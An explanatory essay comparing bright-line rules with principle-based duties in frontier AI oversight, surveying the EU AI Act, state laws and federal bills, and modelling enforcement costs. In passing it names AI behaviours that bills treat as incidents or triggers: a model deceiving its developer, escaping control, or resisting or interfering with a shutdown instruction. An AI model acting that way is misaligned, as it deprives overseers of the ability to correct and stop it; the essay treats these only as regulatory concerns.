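# The case for bright-line rules in frontier AI oversight

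## What is a bright-line rule, and what is the alternative?

A bright-line rule is a legal requirement whose breach an inspector can establish from facts, with little judgement. A breach might be a missed deadline, a number above the limit, or a required safeguard that is missing. The alternative is a principle, an open-ended duty such as "take reasonable care", whose meaning regulators and courts settle case by case. Governments that want to oversee frontier developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current capability, have to decide how much of each to write into law.

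The same aim can become very different law depending on the wording. Take the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies them has the model, and can run it without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. In a report on securing weights, RAND (2024), a US research organisation, describes five levels of security and lists safeguards for each. A legislator working from that material could write the aim in at least four ways:

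1. AI systems shall be secure.
2. Developers shall protect model weights against most opportunistic attacks by professional hackers.
3. Developers shall encrypt stored weights and hold the keys in a key management system.
4. Developers shall encrypt stored weights with at least 256-bit encryption.

(The wordings are illustrations. RAND offers its lists as information for security teams and says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.)

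The first wording specifies neither an asset nor an attacker, so two firms could obey it in good faith and have very different defences. RAND makes much the same complaint about flexible cybersecurity frameworks in general, where organisations left to define their own needs reach "wildly different conceptions" of robust security. The second wording specifies both, so a developer knows roughly how strong its defences must be, but experts can differ in their forecasts of whether those defences would hold. The third requires developers to install a security control, meaning a specific protective measure, so an inspector has something to look for, but it doesn't specify how strong the encryption must be. The fourth specifies the strength, so 128-bit encryption would not comply, although it is enough for the lowest of RAND's levels.

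However, a firm could satisfy the fourth wording to the letter and still lose its weights to an employee with legitimate access. The 256-bit figure comes from RAND's second level, whose threat model excludes insiders, although RAND counts them among the biggest risks to a system secured at that level. Encryption strength is a proxy, a measurable substitute for what a rule is meant to achieve, and much of the argument over bright lines is about the gap between the two.

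### The speed limit

Speed rules are the usual illustration. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), a book chapter on frontier AI, contrasts a motorway limit of 70 miles per hour with a duty to drive at "a reasonable speed". Drivers know the limit before they set out, and a speed camera can settle whether they obeyed it. Deciding what speed is reasonable means weighing the rain, the traffic and the state of the road, and a driver may learn only in court that his speed was unreasonable.

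A numerical speed limit forbids some safe driving, such as 75 on a dry, empty road at dawn, and permits some dangerous driving, such as 70 in fog. Legal writers call the first fault over-inclusiveness and the second under-inclusiveness, and Schuett and colleagues list both among the common weaknesses of rules. A principle usually avoids both faults because it applies exactly where its purpose does, at least if the person applying it judges well.

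Lawyers and engineers use the word "standard" in almost opposite ways. Lawyers often call a principle a "standard", so "rules versus standards" in a law review means "rules versus principles", as in the title of Louis Kaplow's 1992 article *Rules Versus Standards*. To an engineer, a standard is a detailed specification issued by a standards body or agency, which a law may adopt by reference.

A rule can contain an exact number and still not be a bright line. A duty to keep the yearly probability of a catastrophe below one in ten million is precise, but no instrument can measure that probability. A requirement to keep model weights on servers and never on laptops contains no number, yet it is easy to check. Bright-line rules also differ from prescriptive requirements, which specify what a firm must do rather than what result it must reach. "Carry out adequate testing" is prescriptive but too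 vague to be a bright line, while a cap on a car's exhaust emissions specifies a result and is a bright line because a meter can check it.

Some AI requirements fall awkwardly between a bright-line rule and its alternative. Schuett and colleagues give the example of a possible rule requiring developers to evaluate a frontier system for dangerous capabilities before release. Whether a developer ran an evaluation is a matter of fact, but deciding whether it was thorough enough to count takes judgement unless the rule also specifies the protocol. Lawmakers would then need to know which protocol is a good one.

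### Who is covered, what they must do, what they may not do

Some bright lines, called trigger thresholds, decide who falls under a law. The best-known ones in AI use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP to pick out general-purpose models with "systemic risk". President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Schuett and colleagues point out that compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, which is only a proxy for the risk it poses. They therefore treat such a threshold as a first filter that requires a developer above it to assess its model's risks, with further duties depending on what the assessment finds.

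A bright-line rule can also require a safeguard, as the 256-bit wording does and a deadline for installing security updates would. In an older example, the US government's biosafety manual sorts laboratory work into levels and specifies containment measures for each, down to where to put handwashing sinks.

A bright line can also forbid an act, as a speed limit does. For AI, Schuett and colleagues mention a list of capabilities no model may have and a limit on the compute a developer may use for training.

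A law could use the same threshold, such as 10^26 FLOP, to require a developer to file a report, install a particular safeguard, or stop training. The threshold is equally precise in each case, but the consequences of setting it in the wrong place differ. A needless report wastes some staff time, while a needless ban prevents a model from being completed. An argument that justifies a reporting threshold may therefore not justify a prohibition.

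### Goal-based regulation and the safety case

The main alternative to bright lines in AI policy is goal-based regulation. The regulator sets a safety goal, such as requiring developers to reduce the risks from their systems "to an acceptable level". Each developer chooses its own means and justifies them, and the regulator judges whether they are good enough. Schuett and colleagues note that British financial regulation works partly in this way. A firm has to show that it builds its business around treating customers fairly, and it works out for itself what that involves. Scholars use several related names (performance-based, outcome-based, management-based regulation) and disagree about whether the approaches really differ. Schuett and colleagues group them under principle-based regulation because all of them are less specific than rules.

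A developer under such a regime could make its justification in a safety case, the form that other dangerous industries have settled on. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define this as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. In their sketch for a frontier model, the claim is that the model, once the public can reach it online, does not pose unacceptable risk, defined as a yearly chance of one in ten million or more of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The argument is that the model could not cause such harm even if it tried, because it falls short of certain capability "red lines". The evidence includes a report from experts on where those red lines lie, results of capability tests, a report by outside testers who tried to make the model misbehave, and a forecast of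 how far better prompting and tools could improve the model after release. The case's stated scope allows for a year of such improvements, and the developer must write a new case once the model outgrows that allowance.

The developer bears the burden of proof throughout, since the reader is supposed to assume that the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. A reviewer inside or outside the company examines the case before it goes to the decision-maker, perhaps the board or a regulator. A set of test results or a checklist of good practices would not qualify, because neither explains why the results or practices amount to safety. The sketch includes red lines, but the developer decides where to draw them and has to defend that choice, whereas under a bright-line law the state decides.

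Safety cases began partly as a reaction against rules. According to Buhl and colleagues, developers in energy, petrochemicals and transport used to prove safety by following specific rules of product design. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that this gave developers little reason to examine the safety of the whole system, and safety cases emerged as an alternative. Some critics think safety cases create false assurance, because a sound one is very hard to write and about as hard to review. Practitioners mostly consider them effective, but Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence either way, so judgments of their effectiveness depend heavily on professional opinion.

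### A spectrum, and three levels of law

So far rules and principles have looked like two boxes. Schuett and colleagues argue that they are the ends of a spectrum, as the four wordings on weight theft suggest, and that mixed forms are much more common in practice than pure ones. Their comparison of the pure forms is still the quickest way to see what changes from one end to the other:

| | Rule | Principle |
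|---|---|---|
| Who decides what the duty requires? | Policymakers | The firm, as it interprets the principle |
| When? | When policymakers draft the rule | When the firm interprets the principle and acts |
| How does the regulator check compliance? | It compares the firm's conduct with the rule | It judges whether the conduct is consistent with the principle |
| How much discretion does the regulator have? | Usually little | Usually a great deal |

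Discretion here means an official's freedom to decide what a duty requires in a given case. Under a principle, the firm interprets the duty first, but an official can later reject that interpretation. The power to decide what the law requires therefore passes from the legislature to the firm and then, on review, to the regulator. A rule also involves judgement, but the drafter exercises it once, in advance, for everyone.

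Schuett and colleagues think it an oversimplification to call a whole regime rule-based or principle-based, because each requirement has its own place on the spectrum. To place a requirement, they ask how well people understand the risk, whether it is clear what conduct would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and how closely the firms' incentives match the public's. On these tests, they would already make duties to report information fairly specific, and would put security controls somewhere in the middle. They say at one point that a wide gap between private and public interests often favours prescribing conduct, or else watching closely how firms apply a principle. But they later say it is unclear whether such a gap favours rules or principles, because a firm that cannot be trusted to interpret a principle may also game a rule.

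The right balance between rules and principles can also change over time. American nuclear regulators began with specific requirements for power plants. From the 1990s they shifted towards principles because they had concluded that the requirements were burdensome and had not prevented major accidents such as the one at Three Mile Island. Schuett and colleagues expect frontier AI regulation to move the other way. They would begin mostly with principles, partly because they think regulators do not yet know enough to write detailed rules, and would make the requirements more specific as good practice emerges.

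Specificity also depends on where in the legal order a requirement sits. Schuett and colleagues separate three levels:

- Legislation is what a legislature passes, such as an Act of Congress or of Parliament. The EU's AI Act belongs here, even though its formal title is "Regulation".
- Regulation, in their sense, consists of the rules that an agency or other executive body issues, usually to fill in the detail of legislation.
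- Technical standards come from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization or the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Firms follow them voluntarily, but the choice can have legal effects: in the EU, a firm that complies with a standard from an officially appointed body enjoys a presumption that it complies with the law behind the standard.

Each level adds detail to the one above. An act might oblige developers to protect their weights from theft, an agency might specify which attackers they must withstand, and a technical standard might require 256-bit encryption. Even under what Schuett and colleagues call a rule-based approach, the legislation stays somewhat abstract and most of the precision comes at the lower levels. Someone who wants a broad statute and someone who wants a numerical encryption rule may therefore have the same regime in mind.

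The level also matters because it determines who can correct a number that turns out to be wrong. Legislatures are usually the slowest to revise their work. Standards bodies can be slow too, especially when many parties have to reach consensus, and whether an agency moves faster than a standards body varies by country.

### The claims in dispute

Advocates argue that bright-line rules have four advantages over principles. Regulators can enforce the rules and auditors can check compliance more easily, because the work is largely comparing facts with a text. The rules also leave officials less discretion, and so less room for arbitrary decisions and for regulatory capture, in which a regulator's decisions come to serve the interests of the firms it regulates. A developer with skilled staff and a persuasive document will find it harder to argue its way past a fixed requirement than past a goal.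 Finally, small developers can use a clear threshold to work out their obligations without needing a lawyer to guess what a regulator might consider reasonable.

Opponents of bright-line rules argue that AI changes so quickly that a rule that fits today's systems may soon require the wrong thing or miss the systems that matter. They also object that the people writing the rules would know less about the technology than the companies subject to them.

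## Which bright lines do frontier AI laws and bills draw today?

By December 2026 the European Union and three American states had passed laws on the most capable AI models, and members of Congress had put forward several proposals. These texts contain many numbers, but most determine which companies are covered or how quickly a company must report an accident. Few concern how safe a model has to be. The texts usually leave that to a plan the developer writes for itself, though a few proposals would set more of the requirements in law.

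The provisions fall into four kinds: trigger thresholds, specific duties (such as filing a report within 72 hours), prohibitions, and open-ended duties, which are principles. A prohibition can be sharp or vague, depending on how the drafter describes the forbidden act. A single clause can mix these kinds. For example, a duty to publish a safety plan is specific, because the plan either is on the company's website or isn't, but the clause may not specify what the plan has to achieve.

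### The texts and their status

The EU's AI Act is the furthest along. Its duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that breach these duties up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California was the first US state to enact a frontier AI law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), which was amended to bring it closer to California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, takes effect on the same day. Its outside audit requirement starts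 in January 2028, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Of the three state laws, only California's currently binds developers.

Congress has passed none of the federal proposals. The most detailed is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. They introduced it on 23 July 2026, and it went to committee the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Democrats then won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is now rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes.

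Two other bills have published texts. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in July 2026. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee.

Other proposals are known mainly from accounts by lawyers and journalists. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 to ban artificial superintelligence. Senator Mark Warner published a broad framework in July that includes a proposed SAFE AI Act. He has since introduced a separate Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act with two other Democrats, as PYMNTS reported in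 *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026). *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, describes a draft bill that Anthropic, a frontier developer, has privately shared with members of Congress. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have been revising a 2023 bill. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* cites Politico's unnamed sources for the content of their drafts.

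Any bill still pending when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

| Text | Trigger thresholds | Specific duties | Prohibitions | Open-ended duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Over 10^25 FLOP, with exceptions both ways | Notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold | None specific to frontier models | Assess and reduce systemic risk; keep "adequate" cybersecurity |
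| California SB 53 (in force) | Over 10^26 FLOP; over $500 million yearly revenue for the fullest duties | Publish a safety plan and a report on each new model; report incidents within 15 days | None on building or releasing a model | The content of the safety plan |
| New York RAISE (from January 2027) | As California | Similar to California, with incident reports within 72 hours | None on building or releasing a model | The content of the safety plan |
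| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | As California | As New York, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 | None on building or releasing a model | The content of the safety plan |
| FRONTIER Act (House bill) | Over 10^26 FLOP; two higher tiers by revenue and AI spending | Safety plan, yearly audit, registration, 72-hour incident reports | Operating without registration; breaching an emergency order | "Acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" |
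| AI Kill Switch Act (House bill) | Over $100 million of compute; at least $500 million revenue from the technology | Keep the ability to shut a system down; report incidents within 15 days | Breaching an emergency order | Emergency action "proportionate" to the incident |
| Hawley-Blumenthal (Senate bill) | Over 10^26 FLOP | Take part in government testing; supply code, data and weights on request | Deploying a model without taking part | None for developers |
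| Warner's framework | Not reported | A process for testing and verifying models | Software meant to bypass AI safety controls | Not reported |
| Anthropic's draft | Very large models, plus over $500 million AI revenue or $1 billion research spending a year | Testing, published plans, regular outside review | Releasing or using a model that a court has blocked | Whether a risk is foreseeable and near |
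| Sanders-Casar (bill in both houses) | The definition of superintelligence | None reported | Superintelligence; a pause on advanced development | None reported |
| Thune-Klobuchar-Cruz (talks) | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Responsibility for mitigating a model's harms |

### Who comes under the law

The compute thresholds are the brightest lines in these texts, but the EU's is less firm than California's. A developer above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP can avoid classification by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, as Maldonado explains in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an article for the Center for Data Innovation. California doesn't offer developers above its threshold of 10^26 FLOP that option. The European Commission can also designate smaller models directly.

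New York nearly drew a different line. According to Maldonado, the RAISE Act at first had a floor of $100 million in computing costs and covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. Amendments in March 2026 removed both. The law firm Morrison Foerster writes in *New York Amends the RAISE Act* that the legislature also adopted California's test for a "large" developer, which is revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The three state laws now cover much the same companies.

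The FRONTIER Act uses the same compute figure and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. For developers above that line, it adds two tiers based on revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months. A large developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a very large developer, those thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. Spending matters because a laboratory can build a powerful model before it sells much. A company with $100 million in sales over three years and $2 billion in AI spending would be a large developer under this bill but not under California's law.

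Officials' power to move these lines varies oddly. The Under Secretary of Commerce who would run the FRONTIER Act could raise its thresholds but never lower them, so if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing, Congress would have to act. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition in either direction, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it. The AI Kill Switch Act goes to the other extreme and requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to update its definitions every year. (Its $100 million line also depends on the going price of cloud computing, so it represents more computation whenever the price falls.)

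### What they must file, and when

Most of a covered company's specific duties concern documents. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main duties under the California law: publish a safety framework, publish a report before making a new model available, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency office, and report critical safety incidents. Incident reports are due within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's final law kept a 72-hour deadline, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Illinois has the same deadline, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

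A deadline in hours is a bright line only if people agree on when the clock starts. The FRONTIER Act gives a developer 72 hours to report from when it "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that a critical safety incident has occurred. Theft of model weights is a fairly clear example of such an incident. The bill also covers "loss of control" of a model, which it doesn't define, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Two careful engineers could look at the same log and disagree about whether either of these had happened, and therefore about whether the developer owed a report that could be late.

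Audit requirements have been harder to enact than deadlines. Legislators in New York and California put mandatory outside review into their bills and then removed it, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and international rules up to June 2026 by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Illinois kept it and became the first state to require a yearly independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

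The FRONTIER Act would make a similar audit a federal requirement. Some of the bill's sharpest lines are about the auditor. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its own safety framework, so the developer would write most of the standards it is audited against.

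### The plan that the company writes

Nearly all these regimes centre on a safety framework. CSIS compared nine texts, including six state bills, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine shared four elements: a safety framework, its publication, an assessment of risks, and measures to reduce them. They differed much more over which companies and harms to cover.

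The FRONTIER Act leaves much of the content of such a framework to the developer. A developer must describe how it identifies risk thresholds, how it tests a model against them, and how it decides whether to release the model. The bill doesn't set the thresholds or say what should happen when a model crosses one. The framework must also describe the cybersecurity that protects unpublished weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. Compared with the four wordings of the weight-theft rule discussed earlier, this requirement is close to the vaguest, because it specifies the asset to protect but not the attacker to withstand, the controls to install or the strength of encryption.

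A framework can still bind the developer that writes it, because the developer must comply with it or face fines of up to $1 million a day. A company that promises 256-bit encryption, for example, has set itself a bright line. But the company chose that line, and it may later loosen the promise if it publishes a justification within 30 days. The threat of fines presumably also gives cautious companies a reason to promise less from the start.

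However, the detail may end up outside the bill's text. The bill would give the Under Secretary 180 days to issue "minimum requirements" for frameworks. Those requirements could name specific safeguards or contain only generalities. Schuett and colleagues expect most precision to appear at this lower level, so anyone reading only the statute could underestimate how strict the regime would become.

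Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed private verifier would also judge, at least every six months, whether very large developers achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks, but provides no unit for measuring either. Applicants for a verifier's licence would propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary would approve them. The civil penalties in this part of the bill are for failing to hire the verifier, give it access, or answer its reports. There is no fine simply for falling short of the acceptable level, although later regulations could require corrective action in some circumstances.

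European law produces a similar result through principles that bind the company directly. The AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and mitigate those risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and maintain an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection". A voluntary code of practice adds detail, including reporting deadlines that vary with the severity of the incident, and it too relies on a framework that the company writes. The difference is that the Commission can challenge a company's approach as inadequate under the Act itself.

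The American state laws have less of this backstop. In the findings at the start of California SB 53 (2025), the legislature says it hopes developers will take "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. The findings in New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* use almost the same words. But findings explain why a legislature acted and don't create a duty to take care.

### Lines about the system itself

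The AI Kill Switch Act is the clearest exception to this pattern because it would require a specific safeguard. Under rules that the Secretary of Homeland Security must issue, a covered company would have to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down. An inspector could ask for a demonstration. Fines would run to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, although a company that fixes a minor breach or technical defect within 30 days of discovering it would commit no violation.

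Even so, the bill sets no maximum time for a shutdown, so a system that takes two days to stop would seem to qualify, at least until the Secretary wrote a stricter rule. The bill also goes against a trend. CSIS had found that shutdown requirements lost support after Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, which contained one, in 2024, and that the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York all left them out.

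The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would impose a different kind of hard prohibition, barring developers from releasing a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP unless they take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over what the department requests. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day, whereas the other bills set only maximum penalties. But the model wouldn't have to pass the tests. The department would give the developer a report on the risks it found, and the developer could then release the model without breaking this law, however badly it had done. The department would have 360 days to recommend permanent rules to Congress, possibly including licensing, so the bright line would serve to gather evidence before a safety standard is set.

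The FRONTIER Act's registration requirement is also a prohibition, and probably the easiest one to enforce. It is a very clear rule about paperwork. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement listing such things as its addresses, main owners and three contacts. The fine is $10,000 a day.

Warner's framework addresses safety more directly. According to Crowell & Moring, his proposed SAFE AI Act would prohibit software meant to bypass AI safety controls. Courts would have to decide what a program was meant to do, but they are used to deciding questions of purpose.

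The Sanders-Casar bill would go furthest, permanently banning superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. The agency's existence would be easy to verify, but the ban's scope is less clear. According to a summary quoted by WLRN, the ban would cover systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that could dominate humans. Crowell & Moring list further criteria, such as the ability to accelerate AI research and to keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. Read literally, the research criterion could describe even a useful coding assistant. How far the ban reaches would depend on how the criteria combine, and on which humans and which tasks serve as the comparison.

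### Deaths, dollars and forecasts

The casualty and damage figures throughout these texts set how large a disaster a developer should plan for, rather than a limit on harm. The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk partly by the chance of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also uses the figure of 50. Both definitions depend on a "foreseeable and material risk" of such an event, which an official cannot establish by counting casualties because the event has yet to happen. The figures also leave open how likely the event must be.

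This matters most where the government may stop a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending". The order could depend on whether specified safeguards are in place, so the Secretary could in effect set a bright-line rule for one developer. The bill sets firmer limits on the procedure than on the finding of risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary makes a new finding, and breaches would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day.

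Anthropic's draft uses the same figures but leaves the decision to a judge. According to Baker Botts, the Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal court in Washington to halt a model. It could do so only if it foresaw a disaster in the near future that would cost over $1 billion or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. These conditions are narrower than a general duty of care, but the court would still be weighing expert predictions.

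By contrast, the AI Kill Switch Act has a line based on damage that has already occurred. If a model's unintended conduct causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage, that counts as a "covered incident" and the government may order a shutdown. People may dispute whether the model caused the harm, but investigators would at least have an event to examine. The drawback is that the government can't act under this trigger until the harm is done. The bill partly makes up for this with other triggers, such as a system interfering with a lawful instruction to shut down.

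### What no law yet fixes

None of the four enacted laws sets a minimum strength of encryption for model weights, a number of people who must approve access to them, or a score on a dangerous-capability test above which a developer may not release a model. Neither do the texts of the FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act or the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. The rewrite of the FRONTIER Act that Lau and colleagues describe would add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. It would also expand incident reporting and preserve stricter state laws, which the July version would have overridden. As reported, these changes would still not cap a model's capabilities. The Senate drafts move towards a general principle instead. WLRN reports that they would make companies legally responsible for mitigating their models'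 harms.

Neither the Global Call for AI Red Lines nor the White House accord sets a binding bright line. The Global Call, an appeal from September 2025, urged governments to agree on international limits for AI by the end of 2026, but left them to negotiate what the limits should be. The voluntary White House accord, which six technology companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press.

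According to CSIS, the laws took their current form because the heaviest state proposals failed and the ones that passed mirrored what the industry was already doing. Companies already published their own frameworks, so a duty to publish one required little change. A legislature that wanted to require a particular defence or forbid a particular capability would have had to choose it and then defend that choice against the firms it regulates.

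## Are specific rules easier to enforce and audit?

Enforcing a law involves deciding what it requires and checking whether a particular firm complied. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from principles by when officials decide what the law requires. Under a rule, they decide before anyone acts, whereas under a principle they decide afterwards, when they have a case in front of them. A rule takes more work to write, because the drafter has to research the answer in advance, but less to apply, because every later inspector can reuse that answer. It saves work overall if inspectors use it often enough.

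A simple version of the argument fits into one inequality. Let W be the cost of writing the law, C the cost of checking one firm against it once, and n the number of checks before someone has to rewrite it. A rule is cheaper overall when

W(rule) + n × C(rule) < W(principle) + n × C(principle)

which is the same as

n > [W(rule) − W(principle)] ÷ [C(principle) − C(rule)]

As an invented example, suppose a rule costs $10 million to write and $50,000 per compliance check. A principle costs $1 million to write but $500,000 per check, because experts must work out what was reasonable each time. The rule costs $9 million more at the start and saves $450,000 per check, so the two break even at 20 checks, when both have cost $11 million. The principle is cheaper with fewer checks ($3.5 million against $10.25 million after five) and more expensive with more ($51 million against $15 million after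 100).

### Few developers, many checks

This is a problem for frontier AI, which has few developers. Six companies signed the White House accord. If a regulator checked each of them once a year against the rule in the example, it would need more than three years to reach 20 checks. If the rule went out of date after two years, the regulator would have made only 12 checks at a cost of $10.6 million, compared with $7 million under the principle.

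A principle such as "take reasonable care" can usually stay as it is when the technology changes, but a specific rule may need revising, and each new version has to save enough to cover the cost of writing it. If every revision costs another $10 million, the rule must be used for 23 checks per version to be cheaper than the principle. If a revision only replaces one number with another, at a cost of perhaps $2 million, five checks are enough. Drafters who expect to revise a rule often should therefore make it easy to revise.

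Advocates of bright lines can reply that a regulator can check the same developer many times a year, on different models, sites and dates. A rule about encrypting weights, checked every quarter at three sites for each of six developers, would produce 72 checks a year and break even in the fourth month. The firms also have to apply the law to themselves. Each firm has to pay to find out what level of care is appropriate under a principle, work the regulator has already done for all of them if there is a rule.

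This reply is good, but it can overstate the cost of applying a principle. Once a regulator has decided that a developer's way of storing encryption keys is reasonable at one site, it won't need to spend another $500,000 to reach the same conclusion at a second site with the same equipment. Past decisions gradually turn a principle into something like a rule. The reply works best where the facts change often but the right answer stays the same, such as whether two people approved each request to copy the weights. It works less well for a question like whether a developer tested its new model thoroughly, because each new model may need different tests, and a drafter would also struggle to specify them in advance.

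The inequality also leaves out the harm from mistakes. An inspector can apply a badly chosen number with very little effort and get the wrong result every time.

Schuett and colleagues accept that specific rules are easier to enforce and that principles cost more, but they would still begin mostly with principles. They assume that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and that frontier developers can cope with some legal uncertainty. They also want regulators and third parties to monitor compliance closely, and governments to build regulatory capacity urgently. In the example, their approach would mean spending $500,000 per check. If a legislature adopted principles but didn't fund the inspectors, nobody would enforce the law.

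### What makes a rule easy to apply

A rule can be specific and still be hard to check. The legal scholar Colin Diver set three tests for a well-made rule: everyone who reads it should understand the same thing (transparency), people should be able to apply it to a real situation without much effort (accessibility), and obeying it should produce the result the drafter wanted (congruence). In *The Politics of Legalism*, Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995) call accessibility "simplicity" and say the three qualities are meant to prevent vagueness, complexity and over-inclusiveness, respectively.

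It is hard to write a rule that is transparent, accessible and well fitted to its purpose. The rule requiring 256-bit encryption of stored weights is transparent and accessible, but it would also apply to a company that publishes its weights for anyone to download, where encryption protects nothing. The drafter can add an exception for published weights, which an inspector can check easily enough. Then a company asks for an exception for weights it intends to publish next month, and the inspector has to investigate its intentions. Another company wants one for old models that are no longer dangerous. Each exception makes the rule fit its purpose better but also makes it harder to apply.

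The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reporting deadline is less transparent than it looks, because the 72 hours start from a "reasonable belief". Its audits could also be inconsistent. Two auditors could count the same three breaches and disagree about whether the developer had "substantially complied", even if every promise in its safety framework were a bright line.

### Who has to prove what

Suppose a developer discovers on Monday that someone has stolen its weights, and reports the theft on Friday. Under a plain 72-hour deadline, the regulator has to prove when the developer found out and when it reported, but not that waiting until Friday was unreasonable. If the developer disputes when it found out, emails and access logs will probably settle the question.

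Suppose the regulator wants to penalise the same developer for failing to take reasonable care of its weights. The theft doesn't prove this, because a careful company can still be robbed. The regulator has to show what a reasonable developer would have done, and its best witnesses probably work for, or recently left, one of the few companies with relevant experience. The developer will bring its own experts and point out that a respected competitor stored its weights in the same way. In an American civil case, the regulator usually has to show that its claim is more likely true than not, so it loses if the judge finds both sides' experts equally convincing.

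With a safety case, the burden of proof is on the developer, so it doesn't get permission to release its model if the experts on both sides are equally convincing. Bright lines therefore have the biggest advantage over principles that officials enforce after the event, such as the AI Act's duty to keep "adequate" cybersecurity. The advantage over prior approval is smaller, but the regulator still has to pay someone to review each safety case.

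Drafters can also use a numerical threshold to shift the burden of proof from the regulator to the developer. The EU's compute threshold partly works this way, since a developer above it has to show why its model should not be classified. The regulator can easily prove that a model is over the threshold, but the developer can still argue that the threshold is in the wrong place.

A bright-line rule makes a breach easier to prove and shortens the legal argument, but the regulator first has to learn of the breach. It can't penalise a developer for reporting a theft late if it never hears about the theft. Most of the evidence will be on the developer's own computers, so inspectors still need access to it.

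### Thirty-one principles against five hundred rules

If specific rules are easier to apply, two inspectors who visit the same place should agree more often when they use them. Hardly anyone has tested this, partly because government agencies don't want to publish evidence that their inspectors disagree. The best evidence comes from nursing homes in Australia and the United States, and it goes against the case for bright-line rules.

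In 1987, after a series of scandals, the Australian government introduced 31 broad "outcome standards" for nursing homes, most of which were principles in the sense used here. Homes had to respect residents' dignity, for example, and provide a homelike environment. State governments, the industry, unions and consumer groups had all agreed to the wording, which critics said was too bland to mean anything. Braithwaite and Braithwaite had just started an international study of nursing-home inspection, and they thought the critics were right. They expected inspectors to disagree constantly about words like "dignity" and "homelike".

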